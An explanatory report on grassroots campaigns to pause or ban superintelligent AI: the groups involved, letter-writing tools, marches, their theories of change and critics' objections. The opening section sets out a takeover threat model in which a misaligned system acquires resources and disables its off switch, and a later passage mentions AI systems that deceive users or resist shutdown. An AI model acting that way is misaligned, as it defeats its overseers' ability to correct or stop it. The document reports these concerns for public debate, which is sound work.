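# Grassroots political action against superintelligence: letters, protests and the growth of a movement

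## The campaign against superintelligence and what it asks of people

Since 2023, small organisations in Europe and North America have urged ordinary people to press their governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, which is artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but several of the largest AI companies openly aim to. The organisations ask supporters to write to legislators, phone their offices, meet them and march.

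Definitions of superintelligence vary. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described it as a hypothetical stage of AI that outperforms the best human minds. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, defines it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A system might out-think every human and still hold less power than a state, so someone could support a ban under one definition but not the other.

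Researchers who fear losing control of superintelligent AI point first to how little its makers understand about it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in a statement for ControlAI that developers could not comply with any effective regulation today because they do not understand what they are building. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville adds that nobody can verify a system that evolves its own code, or predict one more intelligent than its examiners. If such a system were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals other than those its makers intended, people might be unable to stop it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without an off switch, so the system would have reason to acquire resources and disable the switch. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in the United States, goes further in the *Summary*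 (2026) of its proposed treaty, arguing that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Because ControlAI picked its endorsers, their statements show that serious researchers hold this view, but not how many do.

### Four demands

The oldest demand is a pause, a temporary halt to training more powerful AI models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the halt to be "verifiable" but did not explain how it would be verified. They also wanted governments to impose it if the companies refused (Fortune, 2023), but the companies carried on training.

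The meaning of "pause" has broadened since then. PauseAI US seeks a "global, indefinite pause" until people can be confident the technology is safe. In Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, a marcher in London in November 2026 said he wanted an immediate moratorium on training the larger systems until people could do it safely. Since nobody yet knows how to meet such a condition, a halt with no end date would work much like a ban.

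A ban proper is a legal prohibition on building superintelligence, again with no fixed end. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute gathered hundreds of public figures behind one, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. In theory, a ban is narrower than a pause because it forbids only superintelligence and allows less capable systems. But nobody can say in advance exactly which training run would produce superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), therefore limits the scale of AI training and restricts certain research, which is close to what a pause would do.

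Most of the groups hope to get either through a treaty. A national law binds only the companies within its jurisdiction, and PauseAI accepts that China would have to sign the treaty too. Its British branch favours an international agency that would decide when developers may safely build more powerful systems. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto deployment. The branch thinks this could be enforced because so few companies control the supply chain for AI chips.

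The remaining demand is addressed to company heads instead of governments. In June 2026 Stop the AI Race, a protest group, asked the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI to state publicly whether they would pause if every other major AI company did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem this condition addresses, which is that no single company can risk slowing down alone. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said that January that he was open to the idea. But a conditional pledge requires nothing of the signer until every rival has signed, so it is easy to ask for but achieves little by itself. PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug* made the same demand in February 2026 and also called for independent auditors and an international treaty.

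The pledge can also attract people whose main concern is not extinction. The writer Robin Sloan explained his support for Stop the AI Race by saying that businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb existing AI, even if development stopped at once.

### The organisations

PauseAI began in 2023, and by May its members were protesting outside Microsoft's Brussels offices. Da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the organisation has volunteers in more than 15 countries and spent under $600,000 in its first three years. Both hold senior posts in PauseAI, and they wrote the essay partly to raise money. PauseAI publicly demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, which would eventually take the form of a binding treaty. Da Rui and Fournes see its protests as a way to show how many supporters it has and how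 serious they are, and they keep their distance from groups that they expect to foster violence. The British, French and German branches belong to a federation. *One year of PauseAI UK* explains that each national body in the federation is becoming a separate legal entity that raises its own funds. PauseAI US is outside the federation and has its own leaders and approach.

ControlAI, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, works mainly by briefing legislators in private. By its own count, its staff have met more than 300 legislators in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It also produces videos, drafts bills and gives the public tools for writing to the same legislators. Andrea Miotti is its founder and chief executive. In the United States it operates as a 501(c)(4), a class of non-profit with wide freedom to lobby.

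MIRI is by far the oldest of the five and has researched advanced AI for more than two decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) gave the campaign a slogan that now appears on placards. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. It supplies much of the campaign's detailed policy, including the draft treaty of November 2025, which drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

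Stop the AI Race, created by the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, has marched repeatedly since March 2026, usually past the offices of AI companies. In the roughly five months to November, it put three different requests to three different sets of people. One came in September, when *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* announced a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reported that by November the group wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence.

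Pull the Plug has a different focus from the other groups. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, they want citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who deliberate on a policy, to make legally binding decisions about how AI develops. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists surveillance, misinformation, data centres, copyright and damage to the environment as concerns, but does not mention superintelligence. The group nevertheless organised the London march of February 2026 with PauseAI, and many of those present talked to Transformer's reporter about data centres and water. Attendance at such a march therefore overstates the number of people there who oppose superintelligence.

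### What supporters do, and how long it takes

The smallest request is to contact a legislator. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* estimates that an email, a letter or a phone call takes one to three minutes. In Britain, users of ControlAI's *Write to your MP* enter a postcode, and the tool generates an email and sends it to the right Member of Parliament (MP). ControlAI elsewhere says this takes less than a minute. People who want a regular task can use MicroCommit, which takes five minutes a week. PauseAI has listed emailing all of one's elected officials in the United States among its "five minute tasks anyone can do".

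People in other countries can copy a template, ControlAI's *Write to your representative*, adding only the official's name, their own name and their constituency. The letter quotes a statement, signed by heads of AI companies and prominent scientists, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It objects that companies are trying to build superintelligence regardless, and asks the legislator to call publicly for new laws and to help form a coalition aimed at a ban. However, ControlAI's *Ways to take action* advises supporters to refer to upcoming votes, tell personal stories and follow up, which takes longer than filling in the template.

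The campaign also times its appeals to current events. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) urged readers to contact their representatives while the statement was in the news.

Meeting a legislator takes more time than writing to one. PauseAI has written a lobbying guide for Americans with no advocacy experience, and its local organisers arrange meetings with congressional offices to present the group's proposals. The British branch wants as many members of each local group as possible to meet their MP, preferably in person. An in-person meeting probably takes half a day, including preparation and travel.

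New PauseAI members first have a one-to-one call with a volunteer, who asks them to join a local group, start one or join a specialist team. The organisation's guide for local organisers recommends that groups meet for about an hour, between once a week and once a month. In its sample plan, a group tries to persuade its Representative and Senators to support a treaty by getting constituents to make 50 phone calls and send 50 letters, and by placing ten articles or letters in local newspapers. British groups also give a standard talk about AI risk and help arrange transport to protests.

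Joining a march takes about an afternoon. Pull the Plug, for example, scheduled its London march on 5 December 2026 for roughly noon to four. MIRI asks for a less usual commitment, a pledge to march in Washington that takes effect only if 100,000 other people make it. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, offers at least a month's notice once pledges reach that number, barring an emergency.

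### From a legislator's opinion to a law

All of this is grassroots lobbying, in which many ordinary constituents put pressure on legislators. Professional lobbyists offer politicians information, contacts and persistence, while constituents have votes, which help only if the issue affects how they cast them. That depends on the issue's salience, the weight people give it relative to others, especially when they vote. A million people who dislike superintelligence but choose a candidate on prices and hospitals give that candidate little reason to act, whereas a few hundred who will remember the issue at the next election might. PauseAI's British branch has this in mind when it imagines 20 volunteers in every constituency, all emailing their MP and attending the same meeting. Its model is the American sugar industry, whose workers and suppliers once kept a politician's phone ringing for five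 weeks.

Salience also explains why a legislator who agrees may still do nothing. Da Rui and Fournes report that at a conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a Member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. They conclude that the campaign lacks pressure more than it lacks arguments. One politician's remark is weak evidence for that, and asking for public support can be a polite way of declining. Still, the distinction between pressure and arguments is sound. Persuading one legislator gains only one vote, while a law needs a majority, a government willing to enforce it and, if it is to stop a worldwide race, other countries that do the same. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

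Da Rui and Fournes think a pause requires a visible public mandate, political will in several major powers and the capacity to exploit a sudden crisis, and they believe PauseAI can help with each. They think it also requires agreement among elites and a technical framework ready for use, and for those they look mostly to experts and policy organisations. A letter that wins a statement of support therefore achieves a small part of what a pause requires.

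Whether the effort is worth a stranger's time depends on several questions that evidence can at least partly answer. Do constituents' letters change what legislators do, and not only what they say, and does a one-minute template have any effect? Do marches win people over or put them off? Does each new participant bring in others, so that a small movement can become a large one? When people tell pollsters that they oppose superintelligence, how firmly do they mean it, and would it affect their vote? Da Rui and Fournes list among the strongest objections to their own work that public opinion has little influence on a decision like this one, and that a mass movement might become hostile to AI in general. ControlAI warns that superintelligence could arrive before 2030. If it does, a movement that needs 20 years to mature will be too late.

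## The case for writing to legislators and marching

The campaigners' argument rests on five claims. Most legislators have barely heard that AI could cause human extinction. Few constituents write to them about it, so each message stands out. Most of the public already wants AI companies to slow down. People who see others taking part realise they are not alone and join in. Once enough have joined, politicians can act without much risk to their careers. The groups are more confident in some of these claims than in others, and they contradict each other on some points.

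### What legislators know and what they hear

ControlAI sees a lack of basic awareness as the main obstacle to a ban on superintelligence. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that most of the legislators they met had never had anyone explain extinction risk to them, and that most had not heard of the statement on that risk quoted in ControlAI's template letter. The three blame experts, saying that many worry in private but soften their words in public. About half of the British legislators ControlAI briefed went on to support its campaign statement.

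In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez attributes lawmakers' ignorance to their small staffs. A British parliamentarian typically has two to five people and cannot go looking for technical papers. Many were very surprised to learn from her that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to.

Legislators who accept a meeting with ControlAI are not a random sample, but a survey of unbriefed legislators could easily check how much they know. The claim that ignorance stops them from acting is bolder, and it would be wrong if briefed legislators voted and tabled amendments no differently from their colleagues. There is some reason to expect that. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that it was possible to go home "very aware and still not know what to do". Da Rui and Fournes, who blame a lack of pressure,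 imagine a Member of the European Parliament who finds a briefing convincing, files it away as "interesting, probably true" and returns to the issues her constituents write about. Yet PauseAI's *Theory of Change* names politicians' lack of information and emotional understanding as the core problem, so the organisation has published both diagnoses. It also admits that well-informed politicians might refuse to slow AI down because of its economic and strategic benefits.

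Letters are supposed to help with both problems. ControlAI tells supporters that most politicians do not know about the risk and that every call, email and letter changes this. PauseAI US said in an invitation to a letter-writing event that research shows even a handful of letters to a congressional office can have an impact. Experiments on constituent contact can test that claim.

Evidence that politicians' offices hear little about AI is mostly anecdotal. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia recalls a politician's aide saying that no constituent had ever raised AI. The co-founder found this implausible, given how worried Australians said they were in surveys, but later concluded that people can worry about something without writing to a politician about it. In Tasmania, a single letter got a volunteer the offer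 of a meeting.

Letters on superintelligence seem less unusual in the United States. According to Miotti and colleagues, about 30,000 people have used ControlAI's tools to send more than 200,000 messages, most of them to American lawmakers. If only half went to Congress, its 535 members received about 190 each on average. An office could check its correspondence log to see whether a new letter on the subject is still unusual. Each additional letter also makes the next one less unusual, so the claim weakens as the campaign succeeds.

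Da Rui and Fournes, who rely less on rarity, argue that representatives judge mass correspondence by its volume and the effort behind it, and pay little attention to the prose. They take this from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Ordinary letter-writers supply most of the numbers and commitment, while experienced volunteers meet politicians in person to argue the case articulately.

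PauseAI's own tool, Activoice, weakens advocates' argument that a letter shows commitment because its writer took the time to find the right person and think about what to say. The tool lets people send a personalised email in under a minute, and a legislator who knows how such tools work will infer that the sender spent only about that long on it.

ControlAI's plans also depend on getting many people to contact their lawmakers. Miotti and colleagues want to expand a mailing list from 180,000 to 2 million subscribers within a year, on a total budget of $50 million. About 2% of subscribers currently act when asked to contact their lawmakers. If that rate held, one email would prompt about 40,000 people to do so, though Miotti and colleagues assume only that the rate would not fall tenfold. They think electoral campaigns could notice the issue if these responses were concentrated in a few swing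 states.

### From private agreement to public numbers

All of this assumes that there are enough sympathetic people to recruit. PauseAI says that a large majority of people already want AI slowed down, and that the campaign therefore has enough public support. Da Rui and Fournes say that about 200 people a month apply to volunteer, more than the federation as a whole can take in. They wrote this in a fundraising essay, so they had a reason to stress the federation's limited capacity.

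Polls can show how many people agree, but the campaign needs people who still agree when told the costs and who are willing to act. If support collapsed once a pollster mentioned slower economic growth or a Chinese lead, the campaign could not rely on it. Even among people who cared enough to give ControlAI an email address, numbers fall quickly as the request becomes more demanding. ControlAI has 180,000 subscribers, but Miotti and colleagues count about 30,000 supporters who have contacted a lawmaker, 2,000 who have agreed to spend five minutes a week and dozens who have come to a pilot event in person.

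Campaigners answer that many people stay quiet because they think their concern is unusual. Da Rui and Fournes expect that as voicing concern becomes normal, a "preference cascade" can begin, in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. This is the snowball theory, the claim that a small rise in participation draws in more people until the cause becomes a major political issue. *What we can do to prevent extinction by AI* therefore asks readers to talk about their fears, including the fear that AI might kill everyone.

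ControlAI states the theory most explicitly. García Martínez writes that once enough people know about the problem, the effects of raising awareness "compound rather than reset with each new conversation". She says this happened in the British Parliament, where the first supporters were the hardest to win because signing seemed risky and nobody else had done it. From about 10 supporters to somewhere between 40 and 50, support grew in step with the number of briefings. After that, supporters introduced ControlAI to their colleagues, more constituents sent emails and each new signature took less work. Elsewhere ControlAI applies the idea to other countries, saying that its staff in Canada, Germany and the United States could begin by pointing to dozens of British supporters.

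That account is plausible, but she does not say how many briefings each signature took before and after the supposed turning point. If the hundredth signature took as many briefings as the thirtieth, the earlier signatures were not making later ones easier to get. She also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress, which would have made later meetings easier anyway. Even if support did build on itself among parliamentarians, who work together and notice what their colleagues sign, that would not show that it can do so among voters.

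PauseAI's British branch expects rapid growth for a different reason. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the branch supposes that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI, and that these thresholds form a bell curve across the population. As AI improves, more people reach their threshold, so on this model new marchers join because of AI progress and earlier marchers have little influence. The branch's director, Joseph Miller, told a commenter that attendance at its protests is always strongly correlated with the work put into organising them, which also suggests that growth doesn't come from marchers attracting more marchers. If he is right, newcomers who help to organise a march might add several people to it, rather than only themselves.

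Da Rui and Fournes make a similar distinction. They think small actions can spread through broad publicity, but people take a public stand that requires sacrifice only after repeated contact with others they trust. So a stranger who sees a march on the news might send an email, but is less likely to start a local group.

The groups also disagree about whether small marches help. PauseAI says even small protests help recruit members and can get very good media coverage because the subject is fairly new. Soares and Yudkowsky's site, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, warns that marches "can send the wrong message if they're small", so their pledge to march in Washington takes effect only at 100,000 signatures. In the meantime, the site offers help with contacting representatives. One reader, apriiori, recommended that help in *my letter to my representatives on super ai* (2025) and wrote to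 a Representative and both Senators as a worried constituent from Portland.

The pledge is also a rough test of the idea that people hold back for fear of being alone. In the study of crowds, a person's threshold is the number of others who must already be taking part before they join. Anyone with a threshold of 100,000 or less can sign without risking marching in an embarrassingly small crowd. If fear of isolation were the main obstacle, signatures should come easily once people hear about the pledge. By the end of May 2026 it had 1,056, about 1% of the target. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because most potential marchers had probably never seen the page. The evidence would be much stronger if the pledge were well publicised and still stalled at a few thousand signatures.

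### What makes it safe for a politician to act

Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, and da Rui compare politicians to fund managers. A manager who loses money along with everyone else keeps most clients, but one who loses money alone goes out of business. They make the same point with a parable about choosing a restaurant for a date, in which nobody blames the person who picked it if the restaurant is full but disappointing. Likewise, a politician who backs a pause no longer stands out once a large, respectable movement supports it.

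ControlAI's experience in Britain is mixed evidence for this. Parliamentary staff and MPs told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians have since done so. They evidently needed less political cover than expected, and the first few dozen signed without a mass movement behind them. But signing a statement carries little risk compared with voting against the government or fighting a large industry, and politicians might well want public support before doing either of those.

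Countries have also agreed international restrictions without mass public pressure. Da Rui and Fournes themselves cite the moratorium on human cloning, which had no strong political constituency, but they argue that the incentives to keep building AI are much stronger. A critic in the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* raised a case that is harder to answer, the American administration's ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, which no mass movement had demanded. One of PauseAI's leaders conceded that policymakers sometimes act without public pressure, but argued that a lasting, internationally coordinated pause needs it, because one executive can undo another's overnight decision. A binding international limit on AI training, adopted and maintained without an organised public behind it, would refute this narrower claim.

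The campaigners are waiting for a focusing event, a sudden and widely reported event that puts an issue on the political agenda. Few of them expect steady growth alone to bring about a treaty. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes one possible scenario, in which an AI catastrophe short of extinction frightens millions of people, PauseAI UK calls a march in Westminster, a million attend and the prime minister promises to open negotiations for a pause. The group can organise the march because it already has volunteers and sign-up pages. This part of the argument is the hardest to test because such crises are rare. It would look doubtful if a serious AI accident moved policy no further in countries with an organised movement than in countries without one.

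Campaigners do not claim that success is likely. Miotti and colleagues put the chance of an international ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, though they say these figures are mostly gut feeling. One hurdle they considered is making superintelligence one of the ten most salient issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.

### One demand or a broad coalition

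Campaigners disagree most about what the growing movement should aim for. ControlAI does not support policies that leave extinction risk unaddressed, and gives moratoriums on AI data centres as an example. But the moratorium proposed in the United States by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is hard to classify this way. According to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data...*, their bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law. The bill cites the 2023 and 2025 open letters against advanced AI, and the law it calls for would protect the future of humanity as well as working families, privacy and civil rights. A broad coalition could easily unite behind the bill, but ControlAI's stated policy would make it hard for the group to join.

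Miotti and colleagues argue for a narrow campaign because a ban would require countries to give up economic and military advantages, so at every stage somebody would propose a half-measure. Only people who understand that nobody must build superintelligence would reject one, while someone who vaguely dislikes AI would probably accept it. At the London march of February 2026, for instance, a musician told Transformer that he favoured licensing legitimate uses of AI. A government could do this without restricting the largest training runs.

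ControlAI came to this view after a first year in which it also campaigned against deepfakes. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk, and its leaders count staff time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. They cite environmentalism as a warning, arguing that the movement welcomed anyone with warm feelings about nature and ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have helped the climate. That summary is harsh, because the movement has also had real victories, such as the treaty against CFCs (the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer), which PauseAI cites as a precedent. But the treaty had a narrow target, so on balance it supports ControlAI's case.

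Others might also take control of a broad movement. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* passed on the worry that more skilful political actors would redirect the public anger that campaigners raised. AI companies, for example, might win an exemption for their own "safety research" while the law stopped everyone else's. PauseAI replied that a clear demand makes it easier to spot tampering. That is a good reason to have one, but it offers less protection if most of the marchers came for something else.

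Frieda Lurken, co-founder of Pull the Plug, told Transformer that campaigners need not choose between present harms and future dangers, and that the two sides had to come together to make an impact. The joint march in London drew about 300 people at its peak, compared with a few dozen at PauseAI's protest the previous summer. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the branch says that the two groups brought equal numbers, so joining forces may have roughly doubled the turnout. If politicians respond to crowds, a campaign weakens itself by turning away artists and opponents of data centres. Present harms are also easier to believe in than extinction. Even García Martínez, who works for the campaign with the narrowest focus, reports that deepfakes led some parliamentarians to seek a deeper understanding of AI.

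A strict message can repel people who want the same policy. In the discussion of *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, one reader agreed with the march's general sentiment and its recommendation, and thought there was a decent chance of joining. But the reader objected to statements beginning "We believe", including the prediction that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone on Earth, because they seemed to be made on behalf of every marcher. ControlAI has made room for such people with a British statement that mentions extinction but calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which is much less than a ban. García Martínez says that talks with parliamentarians turned to prohibition later.

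Whether a coalition persuades newcomers to support a pause is less certain. Da Rui and Fournes claim that at the assembly after the London march, people who had come because of present harms converged on a pause of their own accord. An attendee disputes this in the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, saying that they saw nobody change their mind and that the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The attendee adds that a PauseAI speaker at one of the stops did not mention extinction. A founding director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* includes the harsher objection that PauseAI copies the climate movement and courts every opponent of AI, although there is no scientific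 consensus on AI risk comparable to that on climate change.

Several groups campaign on both the present harms of AI and its larger dangers. Humans in Control, an American organisation founded in January 2026, wants AI safeguards to matter in the 2028 presidential election. Its volunteers talk about scams, jobs and child safety and connect these to the danger of losing control of AI. One way it says it could fail is that people may care about present harms without wanting to organise around larger ones. PauseAI has run a campaign that starts with job losses and moves on to the risk of extinction. But da Rui and Fournes also promise "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment", which is hard to reconcile with marching beside Pull the Plug.

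Which side is right depends largely on what holds legislators back. ControlAI's approach is better if they do not understand the danger, because a crowd with many different grievances will not explain it to them. If they understand it but do not expect to win votes by acting on it, numbers matter more and the coalition has the stronger case, provided that its members stay. A government could test whether they would by offering artists payment for their work and towns a veto over data centres, while doing nothing about superintelligence. If most of the marchers then stopped protesting, a ban was never what brought them out.

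## The case against relying on mass pressure

Many critics of the campaign share its fear of superintelligence but doubt that letters and marches will prevent it. Others, including the Trump administration, think slowing AI down would be the greater mistake.

### Credibility with officials

Until recently, people who worried about AI safety mostly worked from the inside, as government advisers, think-tank staff or researchers at AI companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing rules in the European Union's AI Act, none of which needed a mass movement.

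In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht argues that a mass movement would put AI safety work at risk. Few people follow the expert debate, so many voters and officials will first encounter the subject through a protest. Opponents can then blame all safety researchers for the worst conduct in the movement, especially if the same donors fund both. In 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by a member of Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but a company lobbyist could still raise the episode in any later meeting about safety rules.

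Leicht also worries about astroturfing, the practice of passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous one. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted against a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI. Leicht thinks they did so because the public opposition looked genuine. A politician who hears from 5,000 spontaneous callers assumes many more people agree, but 5,000 callers recruited by a donor-funded group may represent only 5,000 votes. If donors had been building a movement beforehand, supporters of the proposal could have dismissed the calls.

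This is a serious problem for any group that gives supporters a pre-written email to send. But the Senate vote is awkward evidence for it. Leicht himself says that PauseAI played a tiny part in the opposition compared with the push led by Steve Bannon, a broadcaster with his own agenda. Senators listened to Bannon's push even though it was also organised.

Some AI safety researchers add that asking for a pause uses up political capital. Companies find it easier to argue against a pause than against basic reporting rules, and a group known for demanding a pause may get less of a hearing when it asks for those rules.

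Campaigners reply that the insiders' victories did not last. Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its act. Da Rui and Fournes also deny that anyone has to choose between insider work and mass pressure. They borrow a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, in which reformers draft policy, rebels protest from the margins, change agents organise the public and ordinary citizens come to see the concern as normal. In their view ControlAI and MIRI are reformers and PauseAI is a change agent, so each needs the others. They admit that the scheme is a rule of thumb.

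The reply shows that insiders need allies, but not that protesters can be useful ones. Biden's order ended because a different president took office, and a few hundred marchers would have been very unlikely to save it. Research on protest tactics can help show whether respectable groups gain or lose when more disruptive groups campaign alongside them.

### The wrong laws

Leicht doubts that arguments about losing control of AI can draw large crowds to protests. A movement that wants mass support will have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and big technology companies, and its members will then judge success by progress on those issues. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm such an alliance. He gave as an example the argument over how much water data centres use.

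Opponents of data centres are far better organised than opponents of superintelligence. They delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the number of organised groups doubled to 833, according to a Data Center Watch analysis reported by Platformer. Several places voted on data centres in November. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes the backlash largely to electricity bills and noise. Trump has already tried to settle the complaint about bills without addressing superintelligence, by asking companies to sign a pledge protecting people's electricity bills and telling data centres to pay energy dividends to local communities.

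Even a disciplined movement might get stuck on an outdated demand. Researchers do not yet know which laws would reduce the danger most, and the answer changes with the technology. Leicht says that a movement built around limiting the computing used to train a model to 10<sup>25</sup> operations would by now be asking for something unworkable. Yet that figure appears in the House version of a bill to ban superintelligence, introduced in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the head of a new federal department would adjust the threshold every year, which answers part of the objection.

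A leader who wants to change the movement's demand has little evidence to show members, because nobody can count extinction risk the way road-safety campaigners could count deaths. Those campaigners could use the figures to justify moving on from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht draws a comparison with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy but could not transfer their support to another. He thought AI safety had no comparable goal, but a month later the Future of Life Institute's statement gave it one, a prohibition on superintelligence. That demand is easy to remember, though the technical rules for implementing it would still have to change.

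Da Rui and Fournes answer that people who care about catastrophic risk would help any serious safety policy, not only a pause. PauseAI can revoke a branch's right to use its name if the branch drifts. Humans in Control relies on training and agreements with volunteers. These measures control what members say but have less effect on how legislators respond. A legislator who receives a thousand letters about AI can respond with a child-safety bill and fairly claim to have listened.

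Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, replied to a critic who doubted that environmentalism had done more good than harm. He said the critic was too comfortable with the status quo, which he considered riskier than a movement, and cited the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the British campaign against XL Bully dogs. The public could easily understand what each of those campaigns demanded and check whether it had been met. A ban on superintelligence is also easy to understand, but it would be much harder to check.

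Leicht would rather see many narrow groups. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Such groups keep to their subject and are less likely to embarrass safety researchers. But most of them could get what they want without any limit on superintelligence, as could the musician on the London march who favoured licensing.

### Half the legislature

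Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in the United States and that his movement must avoid the same outcome "at all costs". Once voters link a cause with one party, politicians in the other party have a reason to oppose it. Such opposition would defeat a treaty, which needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

There are signs that this has begun. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill's sponsors as leading progressives. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that Sanders said candidates had to start talking about the issue immediately. The day after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari said a pause and a ban should be at the top of the Democratic agenda. Republicans and Democrats have also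 diverged in their views of OpenAI. According to Axios (2026), the company's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap is now 12 points. Anthropic's gap is only one point, though, so this is not yet a general split over AI companies.

The campaigners' best answer is that voters in both parties still agree. In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, reported in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026), 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans said developers should not build AI until they can control it. Some Republican politicians also agree. Tech Brew (2025) noted a growing split between Republican populists and the party's allies in Silicon Valley. Weigel (2026), in *The year tech started losing*, found that the fight over data centres had made both Democrats and Republicans sceptical of AI.

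Agreement among voters may not last if party leaders split on the issue, because many people take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from the party they trust. PauseAI therefore chooses language and partners acceptable across the mainstream. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* recommends that AI safety advocates take political positions only where the work requires it, as with treaties and licensing, and stay quiet on matters such as immigration and housing. This advice is sensible but hard to follow. Humans in Control admits that its team needs more political diversity, and its executive director, who has held the post since August, co-founded the climate group 350.org. Campaigners also cannot choose who sponsors a bill.

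The new Congress will show how far the split has gone. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says Democrats might get some help from sceptical Republicans. They would need a lot of it to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach while Trump opposed regulation.

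### Money against opinion

AI companies and their investors can outspend any group of volunteers. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports tens of millions of dollars going into political committees. The best-known evidence that such advantages defeat public opinion is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page.

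Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each, they estimated support among people on middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, who represented economic elites. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups and industries supported or opposed the change. Then they checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

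Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people had almost no effect on policy in a statistical model that also included the affluent and interest groups. The estimated effect was 0.03, against 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Middle-income opinion had seemed to matter when they examined it alone. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

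Critics have raised three main problems:

- **Agreement between the groups.** In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.
- **Measurement.** Omar Bashir, in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), ran simulations and found that the method can greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. He also stressed that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.
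- **Relative support.** Peter Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), showed that the policies the rich like most are usually those that everyone else likes most, so a government following either group would do much the same.

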